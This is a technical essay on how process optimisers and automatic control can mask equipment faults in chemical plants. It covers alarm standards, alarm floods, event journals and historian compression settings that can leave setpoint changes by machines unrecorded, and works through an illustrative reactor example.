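An optimiser designed to protect equipment can mask a fault in the equipment it protects. Suppose that a predictive-maintenance model controls the speed of the reactor's cooling-water pump. The vibration alarm is set at 7 millimetres per second, and the model slows the pump whenever vibration would exceed 6.5. In this example, vibration is proportional to the square of the speed:

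vibration = w × s²

A pump's vibration at full speed rises as its bearings wear, and slowing the pump reduces the vibration in proportion to the square of the speed. In this example, a new pump vibrates at 4 at full speed. Without the model, the alarm would sound when that figure reached 7. With the model, it can reach 9 while the pump still vibrates at 6.5, because the model has cut the speed to √(6.5 ÷ 9), or 85 per cent, of full speed. The vibration reading no longer tracks the wear, so anyone looking for wear would have to watch the speed.

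Slowing a worn pump is often sensible because it may keep the pump running until a planned shutdown. However, the alarm that the model prevented would have prompted the maintenance team to inspect the bearings. Unless the model sends the team a message, the pump may keep wearing without an inspection.

The slower pump can deliver only about 85 per cent of the original maximum flow. That is enough for a clean reactor, which needs 60 per cent, but not for one with 30 per cent fouling, which needs 86 per cent. The plant could compensate for either fault alone, but not quite for both, and neither has caused an alarm.

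### Three cases from aviation

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) draws its examples from aviation, which Norman considered the best documented industrial field. The first is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in February 1985. This would have made the aircraft yaw to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

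The second case, which ended better, comes from a voluntary report filed with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1987. A captain described levelling off at 35,000 feet with all three engines drawing fuel from the number 2 tank. The second officer noticed that the fuel level in the number 3 tank was also falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

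In both cases the evidence was in the cockpit, because these autopilots moved the pilots' own controls. The turned wheel corresponds to the reactor's cooling valve because it showed how much correction the autopilot was applying to keep the aircraft level. Neither pilot in the fuel-leak case noticed the wheel until the second officer had mentioned the gauge. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA flight simulator, where the second officer missed the wheel position even though he had read the incident report. The participants concluded that the wheel position was not a very noticeable clue.

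Norman blames the lack of feedback to the crew, not automation itself. If the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot, he argues, the first officer would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the cause. He also cites a 1979 crash on Cape Cod to show that silence can be dangerous without automation. The captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated during the approach, and the first officer did not realise it because this captain rarely answered his calls anyway.

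The comparison with a talkative first officer is a thought experiment that Norman was still planning to test formally. Unlike an aircraft, a chemical plant has a protection system that can usually shut it down when control fails. If that system works, a similar loss of control in a plant is more likely to end in a shutdown than an accident. In the two cases where automation compensated for the fault, the automation was a conventional autopilot, so these cases are evidence about masking in general, not about AI optimisers.

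Norman also explains why designers leave out the feedback. An autopilot does not need to report its corrections to fly the aircraft, so the designer's task seems complete once the aircraft flies level. Designers could easily make the same omission in an optimiser that a plant judges by its yield.

### Monitoring the adjustments

Quality engineers face a version of this problem in ordinary production. They use control charts, which plot a product measurement over time and signal when it leaves its usual range, so that someone can find and remove the cause. Automatic control compensates for the cause instead, so the chart may show nothing unusual. In 1988, the researcher John MacGregor compared automatic control to "bandaids" that cover up problems engineers ought to fix in the process itself. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, discuss the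 roles of control charts and automatic control and the common misunderstandings about them.

*Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992), in the same issue of *Technometrics*, describes a General Electric plant that used both. The plant made a polymer in five batch reactors and measured the viscosity of each batch. An algorithm used the results to set the amount of catalyst for the next batch.

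The figures from Vander Wiel and colleagues contain a clear example of masking. In a sample of 106 batches from 1988, when operators still chose the catalyst, viscosity typically missed its target by 4.15 units. In a sample of 213 batches from 1989, when the algorithm chose it, the typical miss was 3.48 units. They estimated that if nobody had adjusted the catalyst, the typical miss would have risen from 6.00 units in the first sample to 8.62 in the second. The underlying process had apparently become over 40 per cent more variable while the product became more consistent. The estimate assumes that each gallon of catalyst changed viscosity by a constant 1.5 units, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

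They dealt with the problem by making the control deliberately incomplete. Their rule was:

new catalyst change = 0.8 × last catalyst change − 0.4 × last viscosity error

If the process shifts by δ, the whole shift appears in the first batch. Later batches settle at a remaining error of δ × (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.22), or about 0.26δ, where 0.22 is a constant fitted to the plant's data. Adding an integral term to the controller would in effect replace the 0.8 with 1 and reduce the remaining error to zero. Vander Wiel and colleagues left the term out, at least initially, because they wanted to detect such shifts and remove their causes.

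A chart then tracked the remaining error with two running totals, one for high viscosity and one for low. After each batch, it added the error in its direction to each total, less an allowance of 1.4 units, and reset any negative total to zero. For one group of reactors, it signalled when either total passed 9.45. A process shift of 10.9 units would add an average of 9.5 to the total in the first batch (10.9 − 1.4), so the chart would probably signal within a batch or two. If it did not, the lasting error of 2.8 would keep adding an average of 1.4 per batch.

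The signals led engineers to two faults. One was a catalyst feed valve that left residue in the line and caused spikes in viscosity when certain reactors started or stopped. The other, more serious fault was that the plant's capacity to remove heat sometimes limited the reactions. The engineers reprogrammed the temperature control and began a major rebuild of the heat-exchange system. The standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35 per cent after the plant introduced the algorithm and the chart, though other engineering work was under way at the same time.

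This approach suits a product measurement that can safely stay a little off target, but it is a poor choice for the temperature of a reactor that can run away, where engineers want the full correction. Engineers can instead keep the integral term and chart the adjustments as well as the output. In the example reactor, the temperature chart would stay flat as the wall fouled, while a chart of the coolant valve would climb from 60 to 86 per cent.

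Adjustments may not always be the better series to chart. Vander Wiel and colleagues point out that, when the control rule is known, the outputs and the adjustments contain the same information, because each series can be calculated from the other. In *A control chart pattern recognition system for feedback*, a machine-learning program that classified simple chart patterns was most accurate, at about 94 per cent, when it monitored the output of a process under PID control. That result is compatible with masking, because a program may detect a small or brief disturbance that a person would miss. It is less reassuring for a fault like the reactor's fouling, which changes the temperature by only a thousandth of a degree. *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* (2020) examines how sudden steps and steady ramps appear in both series. Charting the two series separately may make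 it easier to distinguish a disturbance from the controller's response.

### When many variables move at once

A valve can open further for harmless reasons, such as a warm day or a higher production rate. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight conventional controllers, 22 alarms and a separate protection system. In one test, they warmed the cooling water by 3 °C for 40 minutes. The column pressure moved by at most 0.011 bar, about 3 per cent of its distance to the trip. The cooling-water valve opened from about 60 to 69 per cent, using nearly a quarter of its remaining travel.

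The valve was the more sensitive indicator, but nothing had failed. In the illustrative reactor, 13 per cent fouling would produce the same valve movement, from 60 to 69 per cent. A chart sensitive enough to detect that fouling would also signal on warm days, and operators might soon learn to ignore it.

Engineers can correct for some of these effects when the fault is known. For example, they can divide the coolant flow by the heat the reaction produces. This ratio stays constant when production rises but increases when the wall fouls. However, engineers must think of each ratio in advance. Norman made the same point about autopilots, writing that any competent programmer could write a monitor for one kind of compensation, but nobody knew how to write one for every kind.

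An optimiser makes the fault harder to notice because it can spread its compensation over several variables. To keep the fouled reactor at 100 °C, it might open the coolant valve by a few points, cool the feed slightly and reduce the feed rate a little. Each variable could stay within its normal range, so a separate chart of each might show nothing unusual.

Vyas and Mercangöz use principal component analysis, a method for many variables that learns from normal data how measurements usually move together. Their monitor takes in 34 process measurements and the outputs of all eight controllers, so it can detect unusual control effort as well as unusual temperatures and pressures. It calculates one number that rises when the plant moves unusually far along a familiar pattern, and another that rises when the measurements no longer fit the pattern. The monitor confirms a fault when either number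 stays above its threshold for three consecutive readings, taken half a minute apart. The training data included warm cooling water and reduced production, so the monitor had examples of valve movements with harmless causes.

In four tests, the monitor confirmed a biased pressure sensor after 1 minute, a loss of condenser cooling after 1.5 minutes and a failed pump after 2 minutes. The slowest fault, a gradual loss of capacity in a hydrogen vent valve, took 8.5 minutes because the monitor did not confirm it until the pressure had moved far enough. This delay occurred even though the monitor received the controllers' outputs. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test a version without those outputs, so their results do not show how much the outputs helped.

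None of the four tests involved a fault that develops over weeks, as fouling does. Monitors may also miss such a fault because engineers retrain them as a plant changes. If the engineers use recent data from a reactor that is already fouled, the new monitor will treat the higher coolant demand as normal.

Detecting a fault is also easier than identifying it. Across 20 scenarios with one or more faults, a rule-based program ranked a true fault first 14 times, and two language models did so 15 and 18 times. Many of the mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor.

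A wrong response to a fault can be worse than no response. The main experiment in OperAItor let AI agents built on language models change setpoints and start spare equipment after a fault. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. An agent built on OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint. The level controller adjusts the level by drawing product out of the drum, so the lower setpoint made it draw out more while the leak continued. The plant tripped after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

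The agents still helped overall. Without them, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With the same GPT-5 nano agent acting unchecked, 9 did, and when the researchers tested each proposed action in a simulator first, 5 did. In the leaking-drum scenario, the agent with this check cut production and raised a temperature setpoint, which kept liquid in the drum until the leak ended. But the simulator was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the agent decided. A real plant would keep running, and a simulator fitted to a clean reactor would overestimate the cooling left in a fouled one.

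## Why the alarms stay quiet

No alarm sounded while the optimiser raised the illustrative reactor's temperature by 3 °C overnight, and none would sound while deposits on the cooling wall used up most of the reserve cooling. The alarms were working correctly in both cases, because engineers design them to stay quiet while a plant is under control and, by the industry's definitions, an optimiser's setpoint change is part of normal control.

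### What counts as an alarm

Alarm practice in the process industries is based largely on three documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published the first, the guide EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62682 in 2014. IEC (2022) has since issued a second edition of its standard, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of the guide.

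ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, by the safety consultancy exida, explains that under this definition the signal must be addressed to the operator, not to an engineer or a manager. It must also indicate a problem, so a pump that has stopped as planned does not qualify, and the operator must have a defined response that needs to be made promptly. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on both ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, adds that an alarm usually starts when a measurement passes a chosen setting on its way to an undesirable or unsafe value.

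The optimiser's last write, at 9:00 am, raises the reactor's setpoint from 102.95 °C to 103 °C. The equipment is healthy, the value is permitted and the operator doesn't need to act, so by definition the write is not an alarm. According to a sample question for ISA's professional certificate, a condition that requires no operator action should count as an "event".

The standards also include messages that are not alarms. According to exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm*, the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 defined an alert as a notification of an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not meet the criteria for an alarm. It gave no guidance on handling alerts. Engineers also distinguish prompts, which need a timely response during normal operation, from notices, which need no timely response. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) now covers alerts, prompts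 and notices for operators and other staff.

An optimiser's setpoint change fits the definition of a notice, so the standards exclude it from the alarm list, but they do not require plants to withhold it from the operator.

Unlike all of these, a trip acts without operator input. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the operator's job as finding the cause of an alarm and acting on it before the protection system stops the plant. In the illustrative reactor, the operator has to do this while the temperature is between 106 °C and 110 °C.

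The 15-hour drift as a whole is harder to classify than a single write. The OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms* lists the vocabulary of IEC 62682, which defines an alert as a condition that "can require evaluation when time allows". A 3 °C rise in a reactor fits that definition well. But a control system will not add up 60 small writes unless an engineer has configured it to do so.

### Five alarms and one slow drift

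The table shows how five types of alarm would respond to the drift. The reactor and the alarm settings are invented, and the last column leaves out ordinary fluctuation.

| Alarm | What it compares | Setting | During the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Temperature with a fixed value | 106 °C | Temperature reaches 103 °C |
| Deviation | Temperature with the setpoint | 5 °C above | Gap of 0.05 °C after each write |
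| Rate of change | Temperature with its own recent value | 1 °C a minute | 0.2 °C an hour |
| Controller output | Coolant demand with a fixed value | 90% | Demand rises from 60% to about 74% |
| Setpoint | Setpoint with a fixed value | 102 °C | Sounds at 4:00 am |

The absolute alarm is the simplest, and it stays silent because 103 °C is below 106 °C.

A deviation alarm measures the gap between the process variable and the setpoint. A Siemens controller manual describes the reference value as "normally the loop setpoint", and Rockwell Automation's *Function Block Properties dialog box* offers this type of alarm alongside absolute ones. When an optimiser moves the setpoint, it moves the alarm's reference too. In the example, each write moves the setpoint by 0.05 °C, a hundredth of the alarm setting, and the controller closes that gap before the next write.

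Because the deviation alarm moves with the setpoint, it also gives less warning in a real failure. Suppose the cooling fails and the temperature climbs by 0.5 °C a minute. At the old setpoint, the deviation alarm sounds after 10 minutes, at 105 °C, and leaves another 10 minutes before the trip. At the new setpoint it still sounds after 10 minutes, but the temperature is then 108 °C and only 4 minutes remain. The deviation alarm used to give the first warning, 2 minutes before the absolute alarm, but now sounds 4 minutes after it.

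A rate-of-change alarm set at 1 °C a minute responds only to a rise equivalent to 60 °C an hour, which is 300 times faster than a drift of 0.2 °C an hour. If the setting were low enough to catch the drift, normal fluctuations would set off the alarm all day. For example, if the temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C and readings an hour apart fluctuate independently, two such readings typically differ by about 1.4 °C, seven times the hourly drift. Engineers could average the readings over many hours to reduce these false alarms, but the warning would come much later.

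IEC 62682 also has a term for an alarm on a controller's output, which for this reactor is the demand for coolant. The drift alone would not trigger such an alarm set at 90 per cent. The alarm would eventually detect the fouling, because demand at 100 °C reaches 90 per cent when the wall has lost a third of its heat transfer. Only 10 percentage points of reserve cooling would remain by then, but no other alarm in the table would have sounded.

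Some control systems allow an alarm on the setpoint itself. The manual page *PID Controller FCM* lists optional high and low alarms for the setpoint signal. A high limit of 102 °C would produce an alarm at 4:00 am, when the optimiser makes its fortieth write. But if the engineers have allowed the optimiser to go to 103 °C, an operator who investigates at 102 °C will find nothing to correct. The alert then does not meet the definition of an alarm unless the engineers decide that somebody must act at that temperature.

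Honeywell's *Advanced Process Manager Control Functions and Algorithms* (2003) lists the alarms available for a control loop in one of the company's older systems, and none responds to a change of setpoint. The closest is the "advisory deviation" alarm, which compares the process variable with a separate stored value. Honeywell intended that value as a suggested setpoint for the operator to adopt. An engineer could presumably store 100 °C there and leave it, so that the alarm's reference would stay fixed when the optimiser changed the setpoint. If the alarm were set to trigger at a deviation of 4 °C, it would begin to sound during the night. By morning the temperature would be above 104 °C about 16 per cent of the time.

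The Honeywell system checks setpoints that a person types in. If the new value differs from the current one by more than a configured tolerance, the keyboard beeps and the operator has to confirm the entry. An operator who changed a setpoint from 100 °C to 103 °C might have to confirm it. Honeywell describes the check only for manual entries, and steps of 0.05 °C would probably be too small to trigger it anyway.

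### When a setpoint change switches an alarm off

After a large setpoint change, the temperature needs time to reach its new target, and a deviation alarm would otherwise sound in the meantime. Manufacturers prevent this in different ways.

In *Lo Deviation Alarm Suppression*, a discussion among users of Emerson's DeltaV control system, one user quotes the product's documentation as saying that a setpoint change suppresses the deviation alarm until the process variable comes within the alarm's limits or the controller's output reaches its own limit. The user who started the discussion had a controller in remote-cascade mode, in which another program supplies the setpoint. After a setpoint change, the process variable never came within the alarm's limits, so the alarm stayed suppressed and the plant ruined its product. Another user suggested that the controller was still slowly correcting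 the error, which the system treats as normal.

These are anecdotes, and the alarm's behaviour may depend on how each loop is configured. In *Deviation alarm not being suppressed on SP change*, another DeltaV user has the opposite complaint, that the alarm sounded as soon as an operator changed the setpoint.

Omron's small stand-alone temperature controllers use a "standby sequence". Omron's *E5CB* explains that this blocks an alarm until the process first reaches a safe state, which prevents unwanted alarms at start-up. According to the *E5@C Digital Temperature Controllers User's Manual*, a setpoint change, such as a value typed at the panel, restarts the sequence by default and can block the alarm. A change through a remote setpoint does not restart the sequence, so the alarm stays active. Honeywell's description of its deviation alarm includes no such suppression.

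Alarm suppression matters little for the reactor's drift. A step of 0.05 °C leaves the temperature well within a 5 °C limit, so under the DeltaV rule the alarm would be active again almost at once. Suppression matters more when an optimiser makes large moves or keeps writing setpoints while the temperature is already outside the limit. In the second case, a write might suppress the alarm until the cooling valve was fully open. Engineers can test how alarm suppression behaves on their own system before they put an optimiser into closed-loop mode.

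### Response times that go out of date

Engineers decide which alarms a plant should have in a review called alarm rationalisation. For each proposed alarm, they record what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. If ignoring the alarm would have no consequence, or the operator would have nothing to do, it should not become an alarm. Engineers usually set an alarm's priority from the severity of the consequence and the time available (VanCamp, 2016, *Alarm Management By the Numbers*).

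IEC 62682 calls this time the allowable response time, which is the longest the operator can take after the alarm starts and still avoid the consequence. For the reactor's alarm at 106 °C, the record might list a trip and lost production as the consequence, starting the standby cooling pump as the action, and 8 minutes as the time. The 8-minute figure is based on a cooling failure that warms the reactor by 0.5 °C a minute. After the optimiser has moved the reactor to 103 °C, the partial cooling failure described earlier leaves the operator 5.7 minutes.

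Routine checks would not reveal the change. Some plants use enforcement, in which software compares the control system's alarm settings with a master database and restores any that differ. Here the setting would be 106 °C in both places, so the software would change nothing. The OPC Foundation also notes that its alarm standard has no specific field for the allowable response time, so that time normally has to be kept elsewhere, such as in the rationalisation record.

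Lowering the alarm threshold would restore the operator's response time but cause false alarms. To give the operator 8 minutes at the faster rate of 0.7 °C a minute, the alarm would have to sound at 110 − 8 × 0.7 = 104.4 °C. That is only 1.4 standard deviations above the new setpoint, so the temperature would exceed it for almost two hours a day with the cooling working normally.

If 5.7 minutes is too short for the operator to respond, the plant has lost a safeguard that its risk assessment may depend on. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, describes a class of alarms that reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 when the operator responds correctly. Suppose the reactor's cooling fails once in ten years and operators prevent nine in ten of the resulting trips. The protection system then has to act about once a century, or once a decade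 if operators no longer have time to respond.

### Running close to the alarm

An optimiser that holds the reactor near its alarm can also make the alarm sound too often. If the better controller goes offline while the setpoint is at 103 °C, the time spent above 106 °C rises from about two minutes a day to about 96 minutes. If each excursion lasts two minutes, the alarm sounds 48 times a day without any fault in the cooling.

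Operators come to expect nuisance alarms and mostly ignore them or treat them as information, according to VanCamp, an alarm-management specialist at Emerson. Engineers can often quieten such an alarm by delaying it or by adding a deadband, which keeps the alarm active until the temperature has fallen some way below the setting. But a one-minute delay gives the operator one minute less to respond.

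The other remedy is to raise the alarm limit to 108 °C. The temperature would then exceed it for only about 9 minutes a day, setting off four or five alarms. But if a cooling failure raised the temperature by 0.5 °C a minute, the operator would have 4 minutes between alarm and trip instead of 8. At 0.7 °C a minute, the operator would have less than 3.

Widening the limit can also allow the setpoint to rise again. In the example, the engineers calculated the back-off from the alarm setting. If they did so again when the better controller was back in service, the new alarm setting would allow a setpoint of 108 − 3 × 1 = 105 °C, only 5 °C below the trip. The margin to the trip would then be half what it was on the evening when the optimiser began, even though each decision followed the plant's own rules.

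The evidence that optimisers lead plants into this pattern is indirect. VanCamp writes about nuisance alarms in general, not about optimisers, and points out that a repeating alarm can mean the limit was wrongly chosen. In that case, widening the limit is the right correction, but it is a mistake if the limit was sound and the operating point has moved towards it. The OPC Foundation advises that every change to an alarm limit should generate an audit event, which would leave a record of the change.

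### The case for silence

The obvious answer to silent adjustments is an alarm on every write, but most alarm specialists would object. Many plants already give their operators more alarms than they can handle. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with typical figures from three industries:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
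| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

High-priority alarms made up 35 per cent of the total, against a recommended 5 per cent, so the priorities did little to help operators decide what to deal with first. These figures are old, and some plants have since improved their alarm systems.

The recommended average of 144 alarms a day is one every ten minutes. VanCamp gives twice that rate, 12 an hour, as the most an operator can manage over a long period. Both figures come largely from the experience of the companies that helped write the guidance, and VanCamp says more research on operators' performance is needed to confirm them. They are reasonable working targets, but 12 an hour is not a proven safety limit.

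Average alarm rates also hide the worst periods. An alarm flood begins when more than 10 new alarms arrive in 10 minutes and, under EEMUA's definition, ends when a 10-minute interval brings fewer than five. In one system that VanCamp describes, the overall average was 16.5 alarms an hour, just below the 18 at which many plants would take action, but the rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 at other times. A single failure can start a flood. One stopped pump may produce a pump alarm, a low-flow alarm and a low-pressure alarm, and the automatic shutdown of other equipment then adds more.

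ABB, which makes control systems, warns that the whole alarm system becomes useless if the operator is overloaded. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes overload as a frequent factor in industrial disasters. Both have products or guidance to sell, but the mechanism is easy to see, because an operator who gets 200 new messages in ten minutes has three seconds for each.

The reactor's optimiser writes one setpoint every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. If every write raised an alarm, this loop alone would use up two-thirds of the recommended daily total. Ten such loops would produce 960 alarms a day, or 40 an hour. An optimiser that wrote 11 setpoints at once would create an alarm flood every 15 minutes, even with the plant running normally.

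An alarm on every write would make the reactor less safe. When the cooling failed, the alarm at 106 °C would appear in a list full of messages that operators had learned to dismiss, and the operator would have to find it with 5.7 minutes left. Ard (2022), in *An Alarming Trend in Process Control Systems*, writes that the industry is moving towards standards that concentrate on alarms an operator can act on, and an alarm on every write would go against that trend.

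Removing alarms can also leave operators less aware of what the plant is doing. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) reports that plants trying to follow EEMUA 191 may need to cut their alarms by a factor of ten, and that they struggle to do so while maintaining that awareness. Even a message that required no response may have let an operator know that the reactor was getting warmer.

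There is good reason not to raise an alarm for each write, but much less reason to stay silent about their total. The optimiser's 60 writes together raise the reactor from 100 °C to 103 °C, and somebody may well have to respond by lowering the setpoint or deciding to accept the shorter response time. An alert on the accumulated change would add one message to the night's list instead of 60.

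## How logging conventions hide machine-made changes

An engineer who finds the illustrative reactor at 103 °C at 9:00 am should be able to look up how it got there, even though no alarm sounded. Logging settings determine whether the records contain the answer, and the plant may have chosen those settings years before anyone installed an optimiser.

Three records matter here.

| Record | What writes it | What goes into it | Who usually reads it |
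|---|---|---|---|
| Event journal | The control system | Alarms, operator actions, logins and changes of equipment status, each with a time | Operators and engineers investigating an upset |
| Historian | A database that collects readings from the control system | Temperatures, setpoints, valve positions and other values over time | Process engineers and people who build models |
| Optimiser's own log | The optimiser | Its inputs, the targets it calculated and, in some products, the reasons | The supplier and the engineers who maintain it |

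The engineer would check the event journal for who changed the setpoint, the historian for the values it took, and the optimiser's log for the calculation behind each change. But the journal may have no entry for the change, and the historian may have kept only one of the 60 values. That leaves the optimiser's log, but its contents depend on the supplier, and it may be stored on a computer that operators never use.

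### Journals built around people

Emerson's data sheet *DeltaV Event Chronicle* (2018) describes the event journal in its DeltaV control system, which records operator changes, alarms and changes in device status, including who made a change and when. An engineer can double-click on the name "Joe" to see every change he made. According to Emerson's *DeltaV Capabilities for Electronic Records Management and Data Integrity* (2025), the system records all operator actions, with the old and new values of whatever the operator changed. If Joe had typed in a change from 100 °C to 103 °C, the journal would have his name, the time and both values.

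An optimiser's writes usually arrive through the OPC interface and may leave no journal entry. In a 2014 thread on Emerson's user forum, *Traceability of changes done by DeltaV Excel Add-in*, a member named Adam asked how to track thousands of changes he planned to make from a spreadsheet through OPC. Another member, Andre Dicaire, replied that DeltaV does not log OPC writes by default. A setting called "journalDisabled" turns the logging off so that programs that write continuously do not fill the journal.

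In *Updating Alarm Priorities using OPCwatchit or Excel addin (cannot upload change)*, a later thread on the same forum, Scott Thompson recalled that early versions of DeltaV did log these writes, which filled the journal and crashed it. The user who started the thread had changed an alarm's priority through OPC, but the change was missing from the list that engineers use to copy live changes back into the plant's configuration database. The default therefore affects alarms as well as setpoints, because a program could change an alarm's priority without leaving an entry in the journal or on that list.

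Forum posts are weak evidence of how a current system behaves, but Emerson's official documents do not settle the question. The 2025 paper makes the customer responsible for any interface between DeltaV and outside devices. Emerson's *DeltaV OPC UA Servers and Clients* (2025), which covers the newer version of the interface, describes an "access audit trail" of activities by users and systems, but does not specify whether a setpoint written through the interface reaches the event journal. In *OPC Write Journal event disable registry key?*, a user who had changed the setting before could not find it in Emerson's product manual. An engineer can check a particular plant by writing a harmless test value through OPC and searching the journal for it.

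Other products have similar conventions. According to Emerson's manual for the E2, a controller for refrigeration and building equipment, the controller logs any setpoint that a user changes directly, but not real-time values that one application feeds to another. It also omits some user overrides, so machine-made changes are not the only ones missing from the log.

The Foxboro control system has an "operator action journal". Once an engineer enables it, the journal logs changes that operators make through the display and alarm software, and even the muting of an alarm horn, according to AVEVA's *Configure Foxboro DCS Operator Action Journal* (2024). This description doesn't cover setpoint changes that a program writes without using those displays, though another log might capture them.

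ABB's audit log has a wider scope, covering security events and configuration changes as well as operator actions, according to ABB's *800xA Audit Trail*. Each entry includes the time, the computer, the type of operation, the object affected and the "user name of the individual performing the operation", which still implies that a person acted. ABB's description does not mention writes by other programs, so it is unclear whether an optimiser's setpoint changes would appear in the log.

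Suppose the illustrative reactor's control system logs operator actions but not OPC writes. The journal would then record when an operator put the temperature controller into remote mode, perhaps weeks earlier, but nothing about the setpoint between 6:15 pm and 9:00 am. An engineer who did not know about the default could reasonably conclude that the setpoint had not changed.

### How a historian discards values

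The historian should fill this gap because it collects the setpoint's value whoever or whatever changed it. However, most readings in a steady plant repeat what engineers already know, and storing them all slows the database. *Exception, Compression, and their Impacts on PI System Performance* (Bregenzer, 2023) describes how AVEVA's PI System, a widely used historian, filters readings in two stages.

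In the first stage, the exception test, the program that collects the readings compares each new one with the last one it sent to the historian. If they differ by more than a chosen amount, it sends the new reading and the one just before it. It also sends a reading if a maximum time (ten minutes in Bregenzer's examples) has passed since it last sent one. The reactor's setpoint stays at each new value for 15 minutes, so with a ten-minute maximum the program would send all 60 values.

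The second stage, compression, decides which of these readings the historian keeps permanently. AVEVA's *Compression testing* (2025) explains the usual method, called "swinging door" compression, which discards any reading that a straight line between stored readings can reproduce closely enough. Let A be the last stored value, S the most recent reading and D the permitted deviation. If S came t hours after A, the historian calculates two slopes:

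upper slope = (S + D − A) ÷ t

lower slope = (S − D − A) ÷ t

When the next reading arrives, the historian calculates the slope of the line from A to that reading. If the slope is between the two limits, the historian discards S, puts the new reading in its place and recalculates the limits, which can only move closer together. If the slope is outside the limits, the historian stores S permanently and starts again from S.

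This method suits a temperature that rises and falls smoothly. A setpoint stays at one value and then jumps to another, so engineers can mark it as stepped. The historian then uses a simpler rule and stores a reading only if it differs from the last stored value by more than D.

For temperatures, AVEVA's *Compression deviation* (2024) advises a D of 1 or 2 degrees. It also recommends a maximum interval of one work shift, such as 8 hours, after which the historian stores the next reading regardless of its value. Suppose an engineer gives the reactor's setpoint the same 2 °C threshold as its measured temperature, and the historian last stored a setpoint of 100 °C at 6:00 pm. The next stored value must be above 102 °C. The fortieth write only reaches 102 °C, so the historian stores the forty-first, 102.05 °C, at 4:15 am. The next would have to exceed 104.05 °C, which the optimiser never reaches.

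The table shows how many of the 60 writes survive under different settings. It assumes that the historian receives one reading at each write.

| Type of value | Threshold | Maximum interval | Writes stored by 9:00 am | What the historian keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped | 2 °C | None | 1 | 102.05 °C at 4:15 am |
| Stepped | 2 °C | 8 hours | 1 | 101.6 °C at about 2:00 am |
| Stepped | 1 °C | None | 2 | 101.05 °C at 11:15 pm and 102.1 °C at 4:30 am |
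| Continuous | 2 °C | None | 0 | Nothing new |
| Stepped | Zero | Any | 60 | Every write |

The 8-hour maximum does not rescue more of the night's writes, but it does get the final value into the archive. If readings continue to arrive, the historian stores 103 °C at about 10:00 am. Without the maximum, the last stored value remains 102.05 °C for as long as the setpoint stays at 103 °C. (The historian still holds the latest reading separately, so a live display would be correct.)

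The surviving value can also mislead. For the first row, a chart of the stored values shows the setpoint at 100 °C until 4:15 am, when it jumps by 2.05 °C. That looks like a person typing in a new number, so an engineer might spend the morning trying to find out who was at the console then, even though the optimiser had been raising the setpoint since the previous evening.

If nobody marks the setpoint as stepped, the record is distorted in a different way. The 60 values lie on a straight line that rises 0.2 °C an hour, so the swinging-door method discards each one as it arrives. By 9:00 am, the permitted slopes run from 0.067 to 0.333 °C an hour. The setpoint then stays at 103 °C, so the slope from the original 100 °C slowly falls. The historian stores a new value only when that slope drops below 0.067 °C an hour, about 45 hours after the drift began. A chart drawn from the two stored points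 would show the setpoint at 101 °C at 9:00 on the first morning, when it was really 103 °C, an error equal to the 2 °C that the engineer allowed.

Products define thresholds differently. GE Vernova's *About Collector and Archive Compression* explains that the company's collector centres its "deadband" on the last reported value, so half of it applies on each side. A 2 °C deadband therefore passes on any change greater than 1 °C, and two of the 60 writes would get through instead of one.

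The remedy for setpoints is a threshold of zero. Bregenzer recommends zero as a minimum level of filtering for non-critical values in general, not for setpoints specifically, but his reasoning strongly supports using it for them. He advises making the threshold no larger than the instrument's precision, because smaller changes may be noise. His example is a temperature transmitter accurate to within 2 °C. A setpoint has no measurement error because a person or program wrote it, so every change in it is real.

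Engineers also need to mark the setpoint as stepped. Otherwise, if readings arrive only every 15 minutes, even a threshold of zero would preserve only the two ends of the reactor's straight line. Bregenzer's table of settings gives temperatures a 1 °C threshold and valve openings a threshold of zero. The zero threshold for valves also helps with the masking problem, since the slow opening of the coolant valve is the main sign of fouling.

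Storing every setpoint change takes little storage. Bregenzer gives the example of an on/off signal that the system reads once a second. Minimal compression cuts the number of values the historian stores over two days from 172,800 to 15. The reactor's setpoint would add at most 96 values a day. The storage savings that matter are in measurements. An offshore drilling company that Bregenzer worked with had left more than 87 per cent of its recorded variables unfiltered, and its onshore databases were periodically unstable. In a pilot study, better settings reduced the stored data by about 94 per cent.

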